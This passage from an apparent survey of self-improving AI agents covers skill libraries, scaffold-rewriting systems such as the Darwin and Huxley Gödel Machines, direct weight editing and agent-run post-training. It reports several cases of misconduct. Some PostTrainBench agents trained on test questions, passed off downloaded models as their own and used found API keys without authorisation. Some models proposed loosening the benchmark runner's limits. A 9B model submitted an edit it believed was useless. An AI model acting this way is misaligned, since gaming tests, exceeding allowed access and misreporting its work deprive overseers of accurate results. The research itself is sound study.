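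Opus 5.5 wrote tools for playing NetHack, including a program that refused risky actions. One such action is praying, which heals the character only if it is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed too recently. In an early game, the agent bypassed the program, prayed at the wrong time and died. It then added a rule to pray only through the program. The rule saved a later game, but in some later runs the agent ignored it and died the same way.

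### When libraries stop improving

A library is more likely to keep improving if the agent gets outside feedback. Zhong and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 write and revise skills over four rounds on three office tasks. When the model reviewed only its own attempts, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. When it could question a teacher model that had the human-written skills, accuracy rose through all four rounds. Three tasks are too few to establish this, but the chess agents also had outside feedback, from results and Stockfish's ratings.

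Even with feedback, gains can level off. Opus 5.5's average in NetHack jumped to 9,015 in round 10, mostly because of three games, and then varied widely without a lasting rise.

Skills also tend to get longer. *SkillZip* (2026) found that skills grew to about five times their original length over five rounds of automatic revision, as overlapping instructions and narrow exceptions built up. The agent has to read this text whenever it opens the skill. On SkillsBench, human-written skills raised the pass rate by 18 to 19 points on tasks with up to three skills, but by only 10 points on tasks with four or more. The two groups contained different tasks, so the number of skills may not be the cause.

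Larger collections make the right skill harder to find. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested SkillsBench's human-written skills under increasingly realistic conditions. Agents performed worse when they had to decide which skills to open, and worse still when the folder also contained distracting skills from a collection of 34,000.

Long programs don't necessarily cause the same problem, because an agent can run code without reading it. But more code does not mean better results. After ten rounds of NetHack, Opus 5 had 8,237 lines of tool code and averaged 1,919 points, while Opus 5.5 had 2,713 lines and averaged 9,015, though Opus 5.5 had also started well ahead.

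Most remedies delete or merge skills. *SkillFlow* (2026) describes a system that created about 63 skills during training and kept 11. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) tests a rule that deletes any skill the agent has not selected for five rounds in a row. Such a rule keeps the library small, but it would delete a tool the agent needs only occasionally.

The same study merges a new skill into an existing one if their text similarity score is at least 0.8. Guan and colleagues' data suggest why this is risky. On a similar measure, skills for reading JSON and JSONL files scored 0.93, so a threshold of 0.8 would have merged them even though the two formats need different code. Skills for reconciling documents and for combining evidence from several documents scored only 0.59 and would have stayed separate, although a judge model rated them nearly equivalent.

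Deleting a skill can also break others that call it. The system in *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) therefore looks for skills that depended on the deleted one and repairs or discards them. It deletes a skill for a high error rate only after a minimum number of uses, so that it does not discard a good skill because of a few unlucky failures.

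## Agents that rewrite their own program

A faulty tool in a library does harm only when a later run uses it, but a faulty change to the scaffold can affect everything the agent does, including its next edit to itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that accepts a change to itself only with a proof that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after it.

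### Why practical systems test instead

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original Gödel Machine design. Part of the machine continually searches for a formal proof that some change to the machine's code would increase its expected long-term reward. The proof must account for the time spent searching, which the machine could otherwise use to earn reward. When the machine finds a proof, it makes the change permanently.

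Nobody knows how to prove in advance that a change will help an agent built on a language model. Whether a new testing tool helps, for example, depends on how the model reacts to it, and no theory predicts that from the weights. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, note that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another. Practical systems therefore make the change first and then check whether it helped, usually by running the new version on sample tasks. This gives up the guarantee that a proof would provide, since a change can score well by luck or do harm that the tasks don't measure.

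STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), was an early language-model version of this idea. It started with a simple improver, a program that improves other programs, scored it by the quality of the solutions it produced, and then used it on itself. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports that STOP discovered several search strategies this way, including genetic algorithms. But STOP worked only on algorithmic puzzles. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) points out that it could not take on arbitrary software tasks, so it was not a coding agent in the usual sense.

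### How the Darwin Gödel Machine searches

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which has a shell tool and a basic edit tool. It then repeats the following steps, producing one new agent each time.

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one new feature and describes it in the form of a software issue.
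3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two goes on to another 140.
5. The child joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Only children that cannot run or can no longer edit code are thrown away.

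The chance of picking an agent as the parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

For example, an agent that scores 50% and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores 30% and has no children has a weight of about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. The search therefore keeps returning to agents with mediocre scores that it has hardly explored. This helped on SWE-bench Verified, where the final best agent descended from two agents that had each scored below their parents.

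In the second step, o1 also sees the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could propose a feature that simply supplies the right answer. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

### What the search achieved

After 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set.

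The full-set result is a better estimate, because the highest of many scores on 50 tasks tends to be inflated by luck. If the agent did equally well when it repeated the original 50 exercises, it solved about 29% of the other 175, roughly double the starting agent's rate. The improvement was also repeatable. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% on the search exercises, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

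Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three simplified versions.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 exercises | New agents that could still edit code, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent kept | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
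| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |

Dropping the archive removed nearly all the progress, because every later edit had to build on the latest one, however bad it was.

The simplified version, in which the starting agent makes every edit, tests whether it matters that the improver itself changes. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench Verified, so an improver that never got better could have produced most of the full system's 30-point gain. The remaining 11 points and the modified agents' higher rate of working children are evidence that those agents were better editors. This evidence is limited because each version had only one SWE-bench run, and the full system cost about $22,000 to run, compared with about $10,000 for the simplified version. The extra money probably went on testing, since more of the full system's agents qualified for the longer tests.

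### What it changed and what stayed fixed

A human engineer might have made the same changes. Besides the better edit tool, the system added the ability to attempt a task several times, take account of earlier attempts, and use another model call to choose the best solution. These changes make more effective use of the model without altering it.

The weights stayed fixed, and the agents could not change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. They relied on o1 to diagnose their failures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training code, but they did not try this because of the computation it would take. One SWE-bench run already took about two weeks.

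The best SWE-bench agent also outperformed the starting agent with other models. With o3-mini, it scored 33.0%, compared with 23.0% for the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0%. Oddly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse in the starting agent than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 20.0%. The starting agent probably limited both models, which left a lot of room for improvement.

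Transfer was much weaker on Polyglot, where the search used o3-mini for the exercises. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent scored 33.3% and the starting agent 32.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they scored 36.8% and 35.6%. Each gain was about three exercises out of 225, which could easily be chance. Most of the gain on Polyglot seems to have been specific to o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over between models.

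Transfer between the benchmarks was also uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself, but the Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing a solution in a single file, so developing an agent on them may not show which features it needs to find its way around a large project.

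### Choosing which agent should make the next edit

SICA, the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, uses a simpler rule, in which the highest-rated agent so far makes the next edit. Half of an agent's rating depends on its benchmark scores, a quarter on cost and a quarter on speed. SICA's starting agent was more elaborate than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It could call sub-agents and had an overseer, a second model that checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck or had strayed from its task. But it could change a file only by overwriting the whole file. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, SICA wrote better editing tools and a tool for finding where a piece of code is defined.

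SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose unevenly from 17% to 53%. It was 44% at iteration 12, 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. With only 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so the best of 16 scores is likely to be too high. But the last agent scored 51%, so a large part of the gain seems to be real.

SICA improved much less on tasks where the model was already strong. On LiveCodeBench's competition problems, its score rose only from 65% to 71%. In a separate experiment on hard mathematics and science questions, the agent averaged 76% at the start and barely improved. The o3-mini model it used for reasoning scored 87% and 79% on the two question sets by itself. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

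A high score is useful for choosing an agent to do ordinary work, but it is a poor guide to which agent will have good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to estimate this directly. Its name comes from the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the term clade for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The system pools the test results of each agent's clade:

estimate = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

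Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks, but its two children pass only 5 each. Pooling the three results gives A an estimate of 22/60, or 37%. Agent B passes only 9 of 20, but its children pass 13 and 14, so its estimate is 36/60, or 60%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

The system also chooses which agent to edit partly at random. It draws a number for each agent from a range of plausible success rates and edits the agent with the highest draw. The range is wide if the agent's clade has attempted few tasks, so a promising agent with little testing still has a chance. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on an agent that keeps failing.

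Wang and colleagues tested how well the measure each system uses to choose parents predicted the best score an agent's descendants later reached. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for the clade estimate, 0.44 for SICA's scores and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. To avoid circularity, they left the branch containing the best descendant out of the clade estimate. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. When every agent counts equally, the clade estimate's correlation falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44. On Polyglot, the clade estimate's correlation is well above the others with either weighting.

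They also proved that, under strong assumptions, a perfect version of this measure would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. These assumptions include that only the final agent's score matters and that proofs use no resources. The theorem gives a reason to look at descendants, but it does not establish how accurate an estimate from a few hundred test results will be.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA started from the same agent, and each had up to 800 task attempts. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 40.0% to 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for SICA. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine. It more clearly used less computation, 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231, though part of that difference came from running edits and tests in parallel.

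The Huxley-Gödel Machine, using GPT-5 mini, raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4% in a longer search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on about 200 tasks that the search had not used, from a related benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, and roughly matched the 39.6% of SWE-agent, a scaffold designed by people. The gain over the starting agent was 5.3 points on these new tasks, smaller than the 8.2 points on the tasks used in the search.

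### Giving the editor better evidence

Most of these systems look at one failure at a time, which makes it hard to tell a weakness in the agent from a difficulty peculiar to the task. The Mendel Gödel Machine, named after the founder of genetics, compares two records before it makes an edit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, use two kinds of comparison:

- **One agent on two tasks.** If an agent runs out of time on both, for example, the cause is more likely to be in the scaffold.
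- **Two agents on one task.** If one agent succeeds where another fails, the failing agent can look for the difference and write its own version of what worked. The system does not copy code between them.

The comparisons use existing records from the search, so they need no extra tests. But they require different agents to have attempted the same tasks, so the system is more likely to give new agents tasks that earlier agents failed.

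The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel version were each run with Qwen3.6-35B, a small open model, and 200 task attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the Mendel version raised it to 93.2%. The Mendel version reached 74.6% without the comparison between agents and 79.7% without the comparison between tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine ended at 73.3% and the Mendel version at 78.3%, a difference of three tasks out of 60.

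The agents developed on Polyglot also attempted SWE-bench Pro tasks. The Mendel agent scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley agent. These results suggest that comparing records helps, but Liu and colleagues had too little computing time to repeat the searches many times, so luck may account for some of the difference.

### Judging an edit by reading it

Testing is the main expense in these searches. SIFT, the system in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, reduces it by having a judge model read the complete code of two agents and say which is better. The judge sees neither the benchmark tasks nor the results. SIFT compares each new agent with up to ten strong earlier ones, then turns the wins and losses into a strength for every agent using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from match results. If agents i and j have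 strengths θᵢ and θⱼ, the model assumes that

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

so an agent with strength 3 would beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot exercises costs about $6. SIFT still runs these tests, but it can start editing a promising agent before the results arrive.

SIFT scored 35.1% on the full Polyglot set with o3-mini doing the exercises and GPT-5.4 as the judge, and three repeats scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 30.7%, but the results are not quite comparable because SIFT also used a different model to make the edits. SIFT scored 29.8% without a judge and 31.6% with the weaker GPT-5 mini as the judge, so the benefit seems to depend on a strong judge.

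Reading the code can also reveal faults that don't show up in a test score. Fu and colleagues ran a search on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line jobs. The starting agent solved 14 tasks, the top-scoring new agent solved 19, and the one the judge preferred solved 18. All three then attempted the full set of 89 tasks three times. The top scorer averaged 28.1%, below the starting agent's 29.2%, while the judge's choice averaged 36.7%.

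The judge had detected that the top scorer's main new feature, a program for checking answers, was switched off by default, and that the agent's rewritten shell tool was described as retaining earlier commands but started afresh each time. This was a single search, but it illustrates how easily a score on 50 tasks can mislead and how an agent can acquire a feature that does nothing.

### Rewriting without any task scores

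ELITE, described in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), goes further and uses no task results during the search. The model proposes seven improvements and implements each one in a separate copy of the same agent. Automatic checks test whether each copy runs and still has the required parts. The model then reads the working copies, decides which changes fit together, and writes a new version that combines them. If the new version fails a stricter set of checks, the old one stays.

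In one round, one copy had a shell tool that reported whether a command had failed but timed out on very long output. Another copy's tool could read long output but did not report failures. The combined tool did both. A system that selects one whole copy would have lost one of the two features, at least until a later round.

The table gives averages over three searches with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin and Huxley systems used results from the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. None of the systems used the other two benchmarks this way.

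| System | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Cost of a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | $8 |

The systems guided by scores gained more than 26 points on the tasks they had practised on and almost nothing elsewhere. Their gains transferred better with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, but ELITE still scored highest on both other benchmarks. Repeatedly choosing agents by their scores on 60 tasks seems to favour changes that suit those tasks.

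ELITE's gain on SWE-bench Pro cannot come from selecting on the tasks, but much of it may come from starting with a weak agent. In the first successful round of one search, six of the seven edits raised the score by 17 to 23 points, although each was meant to add something different. One explanation is that the starting agent had a defect that most of the edits happened to fix. The combined version scored 81.7%, and eight more rounds raised the score only to 86.7%.

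Without the automatic checks, ELITE's average across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

### How often an edit breaks the agent

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, 39 of the 80 new agents could no longer edit code. That number rose to 54 of 80 when the starting agent made every edit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote those edits.

Newer models appear to break their scaffolds less often, although the checks differ too much for a direct comparison. In one ELITE search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 41 of 48 separate edits passed the automatic checks. Six of the seven rejections were false alarms from an overly strict check, and the other edit had changed a file outside the permitted area. Combining edits was harder, and two of the seven combined versions failed, one because it used tools in the wrong order and the other because it exceeded a limit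 on calls.

An agent can pass a check that its program runs but no longer work well. In that search, two of the five versions that ELITE accepted scored lower than the versions they replaced. One of the separate edits was far worse, leaving an agent that solved only 3.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks.

An edit can also weaken the test. Fu and colleagues report that the model diagnosing failures sometimes proposed longer time limits or more retries in the program that ran the benchmark. They blocked such edits by restricting which files an agent could change.

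### What rewriting adds to current models

The best-known results, 20% to 50% and 17% to 53%, come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, in scaffolds that could only edit a file by replacing the whole thing. The best agents now solve more than 90% of SWE-bench Verified, so neither final score is impressive today. A current model in a good scaffold has less to gain from the same features.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) reports the most informative test with recent models. Each model started with a 49-line scaffold that could run shell commands and do little else. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 new tasks from five benchmarks, read the complete records, and rewrote the scaffold it was running in. The benchmarks ranged from bug fixing to banking support, so a change that suited only one kind of task would gain little.

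On held-out tasks, the new scaffolds scored 4.95 points higher than the original for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.26 points higher for GLM-5.3. Three separate searches with Sol ended within a point of each other. The new scaffolds did about as well as Codex and Claude Code, the professional scaffolds people normally use with these models. Sol's scaffold had grown to 430 lines, with new code to shorten long outputs, condense the conversation history and review finished work.

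It is impressive that a model can match a team of engineers in five rounds, but the small gain also shows how much a strong model can do with a very simple scaffold. Weaker models benefited less. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.93 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse with its rewritten scaffold than with the original.

On five other benchmarks, Sol's scaffold scored an average of about 12.5 points higher than the original. Nearly all of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, which tests the ability to search for information, while scores on the other four hardly changed. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a user should expect on a new kind of work.

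ELITE produced larger gains with Claude Opus 5.5, starting from mini-swe-agent, an established simple scaffold. The score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, from 70.0% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. These results come from one search, and the last two gains probably amount to only three or four tasks each. But they are a sign that self-rewriting can still help a leading model in a scaffold people already use.

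For a single difficult task, retrying may work better than improving the scaffold. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Both methods started from the same well-developed scaffold and were allowed five attempts per task. When the benchmark's tests were available, rewriting the scaffold raised the average single-attempt score from 67.6% to 69.7%. Making five attempts with the original scaffold and using the tests to pick a successful one gave 82.0%.

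An agent in real use rarely has the benchmark's own tests. Without them, five attempts still reached 72.3% when the model picked its own best answer, while rewriting the scaffold scored 67.4%, slightly below the original's 68.2%. This comparison doesn't account for the fact that the rewriting is done once, while every new task needs its own retries. Even a two-point gain could be worthwhile over thousands of tasks, if it held up on new ones.

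Rewriting did better on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, adapting the scaffold to each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold by 80% in relative terms. These games are hard and unfamiliar, and they give detailed feedback during play, so an agent can learn more from each attempt than from a test that only passes or fails.

A rewrite can also change how many tokens an agent uses. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) compares rewriting four scaffold files at once with changing one part at a time under automatic checks and a token limit. The unrestricted rewrite reached 42.5% on held-out tasks by raising the maximum number of turns from 12 to 28 without trimming old output from the conversation, which nearly quadrupled token use to about 452,000 per task. The restricted method used about 47,000, less than half the original scaffold's usage. With another model, Argon, the restricted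 method was also more accurate, at 37.5% compared with 30.0% for the unrestricted rewrite.

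## Changing the model itself: weight edits and training code

Rewriting the scaffold changes how an agent uses its model, but not the model itself. Changing the model means changing its weights, which are billions of numbers with no individual meaning that a person could check. Developers normally set them by gradient descent. A training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce those errors, and repeats this many times.

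An agent can skip training and write new values directly into the weights. It can also run the training by choosing the data and writing the program, or do some of the research and programming for its developer's next model. Work on the next model probably has the largest effect today, but that effect is the hardest to measure because many people and agents contribute at once.

### Editing weights directly

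Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, the tools to edit itself and asked it to get better at competition mathematics without any training. In an earlier experiment by another team, a leading model had instead edited a much smaller one.

Each attempt was a session of a few hours. At the start, the model answered 256 practice problems and received the graded answers. An answer that was still unfinished at the token limit counted as wrong. On each later turn, the model could do one of three things:

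- run Python code that read its weights or replaced some of them
- answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both
- read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next as it processes text

The Python session blocked any code that calculated gradients. The model could run code up to 200 times and could run itself, to answer problems or read hidden states, up to 20 times.

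In one session, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, about 80% of the model's answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it took too long to reach an answer. It compared its hidden states on 20 answers that finished with those on 20 that ran out. The difference between the two averages gave it a direction, u, that seemed to go with failing to stop. The model then weakened this direction in two matrices (tables of weights) in layer 8, replacing each matrix W with

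W − αuuᵀW

Here u has length 1, and α, which the model set to 0.05, is the fraction to remove. If W produces the output (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the part of the output along u is 3. The edit removes 5% of that part, so the edited matrix produces (2.85, 4).

The model found this edit by trial and error. It first edited later layers, where the two kinds of answers differed most, but those edits mostly made it worse.

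It found this out through paired tests. In a paired test, the original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same seed, a number that sets the random choices a model makes as it writes. This removes some of the luck from the comparison, though not all of it, because the software does not reproduce answers exactly. For each problem i, dᵢ is the share of answers that the edited version gets right minus the share that the original gets right. The estimated gain is d̄, the average of dᵢ over all m problems, and its standard error is

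√( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (m(m − 1)) )

Suppose each version of the model answers three problems twice. The edit corrects one answer on each of the first two problems and makes one answer wrong on the third, so the changes in accuracy are +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The average gain is 17 percentage points, but its standard error is 33 points, so the test is far too small to tell whether the edit helped.

The layer 8 edit scored higher in all three of its paired tests, the largest of which had 39 problems. Fan and colleagues then tested it on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a very small gain, though it passed the statistical test they had chosen in advance.

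### Eight sessions with an outside check

Fan and colleagues then added a check that the model could not influence. Before the model could submit an edit, a separate program tested it on 256 reserved problems and reported the result. The model still decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

The 27B model withdrew from five of eight such sessions. In three it found no edit worth keeping, and in the other two it dropped its edit after the check showed a gain of only 0.2 points. The table lists the three edits it submitted.

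| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Accuracy on the 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | – | 57.2% |
| 1 | Raised one setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | Subtracted a direction five times over in layer 63 | 6.6 points | 61.3% |
| 8 | Raised the same setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 63.8% |

Session 8 produced the largest gain on unseen problems, 6.6 points, with an edit that did not use the formula above. Three quarters of this model's layers keep earlier text in a compressed memory that fades over time. The edit raised a setting called the time-step bias in all of these layers. The explanation the model generated was that this makes the memory fade faster, so long reasoning is less likely to get stuck.

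Session 2's edit does use the formula, but with α = 5. Subtracting five times a part of the output reverses that part and makes it four times as large, so the output (3, 4) from the earlier example would become (−12, 4). This is a much more drastic change than weakening the direction, and it would have been hard to predict that it would help.

Accuracy rises down the table, but every session started from the original weights, so the later edits did not build on the earlier ones. Three unrelated edits would be in rising order by chance one time in six.

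The outside check was also poor at ranking the edits. It measured the same gain for session 1's edit, which turned out to be nearly useless, and session 8's, which was the best. A system that kept whichever edit did best in the check would have kept session 2's instead of session 8's. One likely reason is that the check allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, a quarter of the limit in the final test.

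### How much comes from finishing more answers

Almost all of the 6.6-point gain seems to come from fewer answers running out of tokens. Unfinished answers count as wrong. With the original weights, 33.6% of answers ran out and 66.4% finished, so the model got 57.2/66.4, or 86.1%, of its finished answers right. After session 8's edit, only 26.1% ran out, and the model got 63.8/73.9, or 86.3%, of its finished answers right. The same calculation for session 2 gives 86.1%.

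The edits therefore helped the model finish more answers, but the finished answers were not noticeably more accurate. This comparison could miss a small improvement in reasoning, because the additional finished answers were probably to harder problems.

Stopping endless repetition accounts for only part of the gain. In one case, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times and never answered, while the edited model solved the problem. Fan and colleagues counted an answer as a loop only if its last 6,000 characters could be compressed to under 15% of their size. By that measure, only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, about a sixth of those that ran out of tokens. If the edit had stopped every loop and 86% of the looping answers had then been right, accuracy would have risen by about 4.8 points. At least some of the gain must come from answers that were long without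 looping, or that repeated themselves too loosely to count.

A higher token limit might produce much of the same gain without changing the weights, but each answer would then take more compute. Once the model has made the edit, it adds no compute per answer. The gain is still useful, but it comes more from correcting a flaw in how the model answers than from improving its mathematical ability.

### Smaller models that broke themselves

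Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. The 2B model made no edit. About 90% of its code failed, and it said it was a text model with no actual weights to change. The 4B model added random noise to its weights and ran 17 paired tests, in which the edited version solved nothing. It kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end.

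The 9B model submitted its edit, and its accuracy on 200 unseen problems fell from 47.5% to 0%. Every answer became garbled text that ran to the token limit. The model had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a loss of accuracy. Before submitting it, the model had concluded that its changes either made things worse or had no effect.

The outside check that Fan and colleagues added later would have exposed this damage. But the check leaves the decision to the model, and a model that submits an edit it believes is useless might also ignore a bad test result. Automatically rejecting any edit that lowers accuracy would be safer.

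Fan and colleagues conclude that models gain the ability to edit their own weights as they get larger. That is plausible, but each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights, and all four models belong to one family. The 27B model also failed to find an edit worth submitting when it had the same token limit as the smaller models. Its successful sessions used a shorter limit, which made each test faster and let it run more of them.

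### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit to a healthy model fails, it is unclear whether the editor did badly or there was nothing to fix. Fan and colleagues therefore also damaged a copy of the 27B model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with random numbers. The damaged copy solved none of 200 unseen problems. They told the original model that some of the copy's weights were corrupted, but not which ones, and asked it to repair them.

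The model first suspected the early layers, and its first repairs failed. It then calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight in each output matrix it examined. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model capped every weight in the damaged matrix at 15 times the median. It did the same in 19 other matrices because it believed the damage was widespread.

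The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0%. The other 19 changes were therefore unnecessary and lowered the score by 22 percentage points. In later sessions, the model was instructed to test the parts of an edit separately, which could have caught this.

The full repair also worked on tasks the model had not tested. On six sets of image problems, it raised the copy's accuracy from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

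This fault was unusually easy to find. Noise 20 or 60 times as large as the normal spread of the weights had little effect on accuracy, so Fan and colleagues used noise 200 times as large, which stands out in a simple comparison of sizes. The model doing the repair was also running on undamaged weights. The smaller models still failed. The 9B model printed a measure that was about eight times as high for the damaged matrix as for any other, but its output included no comment on the difference.

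### Models that write their own training data

A model can also change its weights through ordinary training if it controls what goes into the training. SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models (2025), is the best-known example. Fan and colleagues describe it as a system in which a model writes its own training data and chooses settings for the update. SEAL calls the data and settings together a self-edit, which a conventional training program then applies by gradient descent.

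For instance, a model might learn an article by rewriting the article's main facts as questions and answers and training on those. At first, the model can't predict which form of the material will help it most. SEAL therefore begins with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to make the model more likely to write the kinds of self-edits that prove useful.

A self-edit is easier for a person to inspect than a change to a matrix, because it consists of text and a few settings. But its effects on the rest of the model are no easier to see, and training on a narrow set of facts can make a model worse at other things. The model also has less control than in a direct edit, because gradient descent determines how each weight changes.

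SEAL comes closer to recursive self-improvement than Fan and colleagues' sessions do, because its reinforcement learning makes the model better at writing later updates. But people designed the reinforcement learning, and the model does not change it.

### Agents that run the whole training job

In SEAL, people build the training system and the model fills in part of it. *PostTrainBench* gives an agent the whole job of post-training, the stage that turns a base model into one that follows instructions and answers questions well. The agent gets a base model with 1 to 4 billion weights, one H100 (a powerful Nvidia GPU) and ten hours. It chooses the data and the method without starter code or human help, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark.

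Each run pairs one of four base models with one of seven target benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, programming, the use of software tools, open-ended conversation and health. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* reports that the base models averaged 7.5%, and that the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, raised this to 23.2%. The companies' own post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%, so the agent closed about 36% of the gap.

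The companies had far more time and computing power than the agents, but they wanted models that were good at many things, while an agent could aim at a single benchmark. This probably explains how GPT-5.1 Codex Max beat Google on BFCL, a test of whether a model calls software tools correctly. Its version of Gemma-3-4B scored 89%, compared with 67% for Google's official version.

These scores are from early 2026 and probably understate what agents can do now, because the longest 50% time horizon has roughly tripled since Opus 4.6.

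A few agents also broke the rules by training on the test questions, and others did so by downloading an existing instruction-tuned model and submitting it as their own work. Some agents found API keys for paid services and used them without authorisation to generate training data.

Cheating by training on the test questions would be especially harmful in self-modification because it is harder to detect than cheating in a scaffold's code. A person could read that code, but training leaves only different weights and a higher score, so the clearest evidence is in the records of the training run.

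PostTrainBench measures skill at training models in general, but the agent never trains itself. Opus 4.6 improved models far smaller than itself, in runs that fit on one GPU. Training a model of its own size would take much more hardware, and the agent would have to improve on the work of the company that built it.

### Adding programs to a network while it trains

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that intervenes while a network is training. The agent reads the network's internal state, looks for something the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, the training objective, the way the weights update or the network's architecture.

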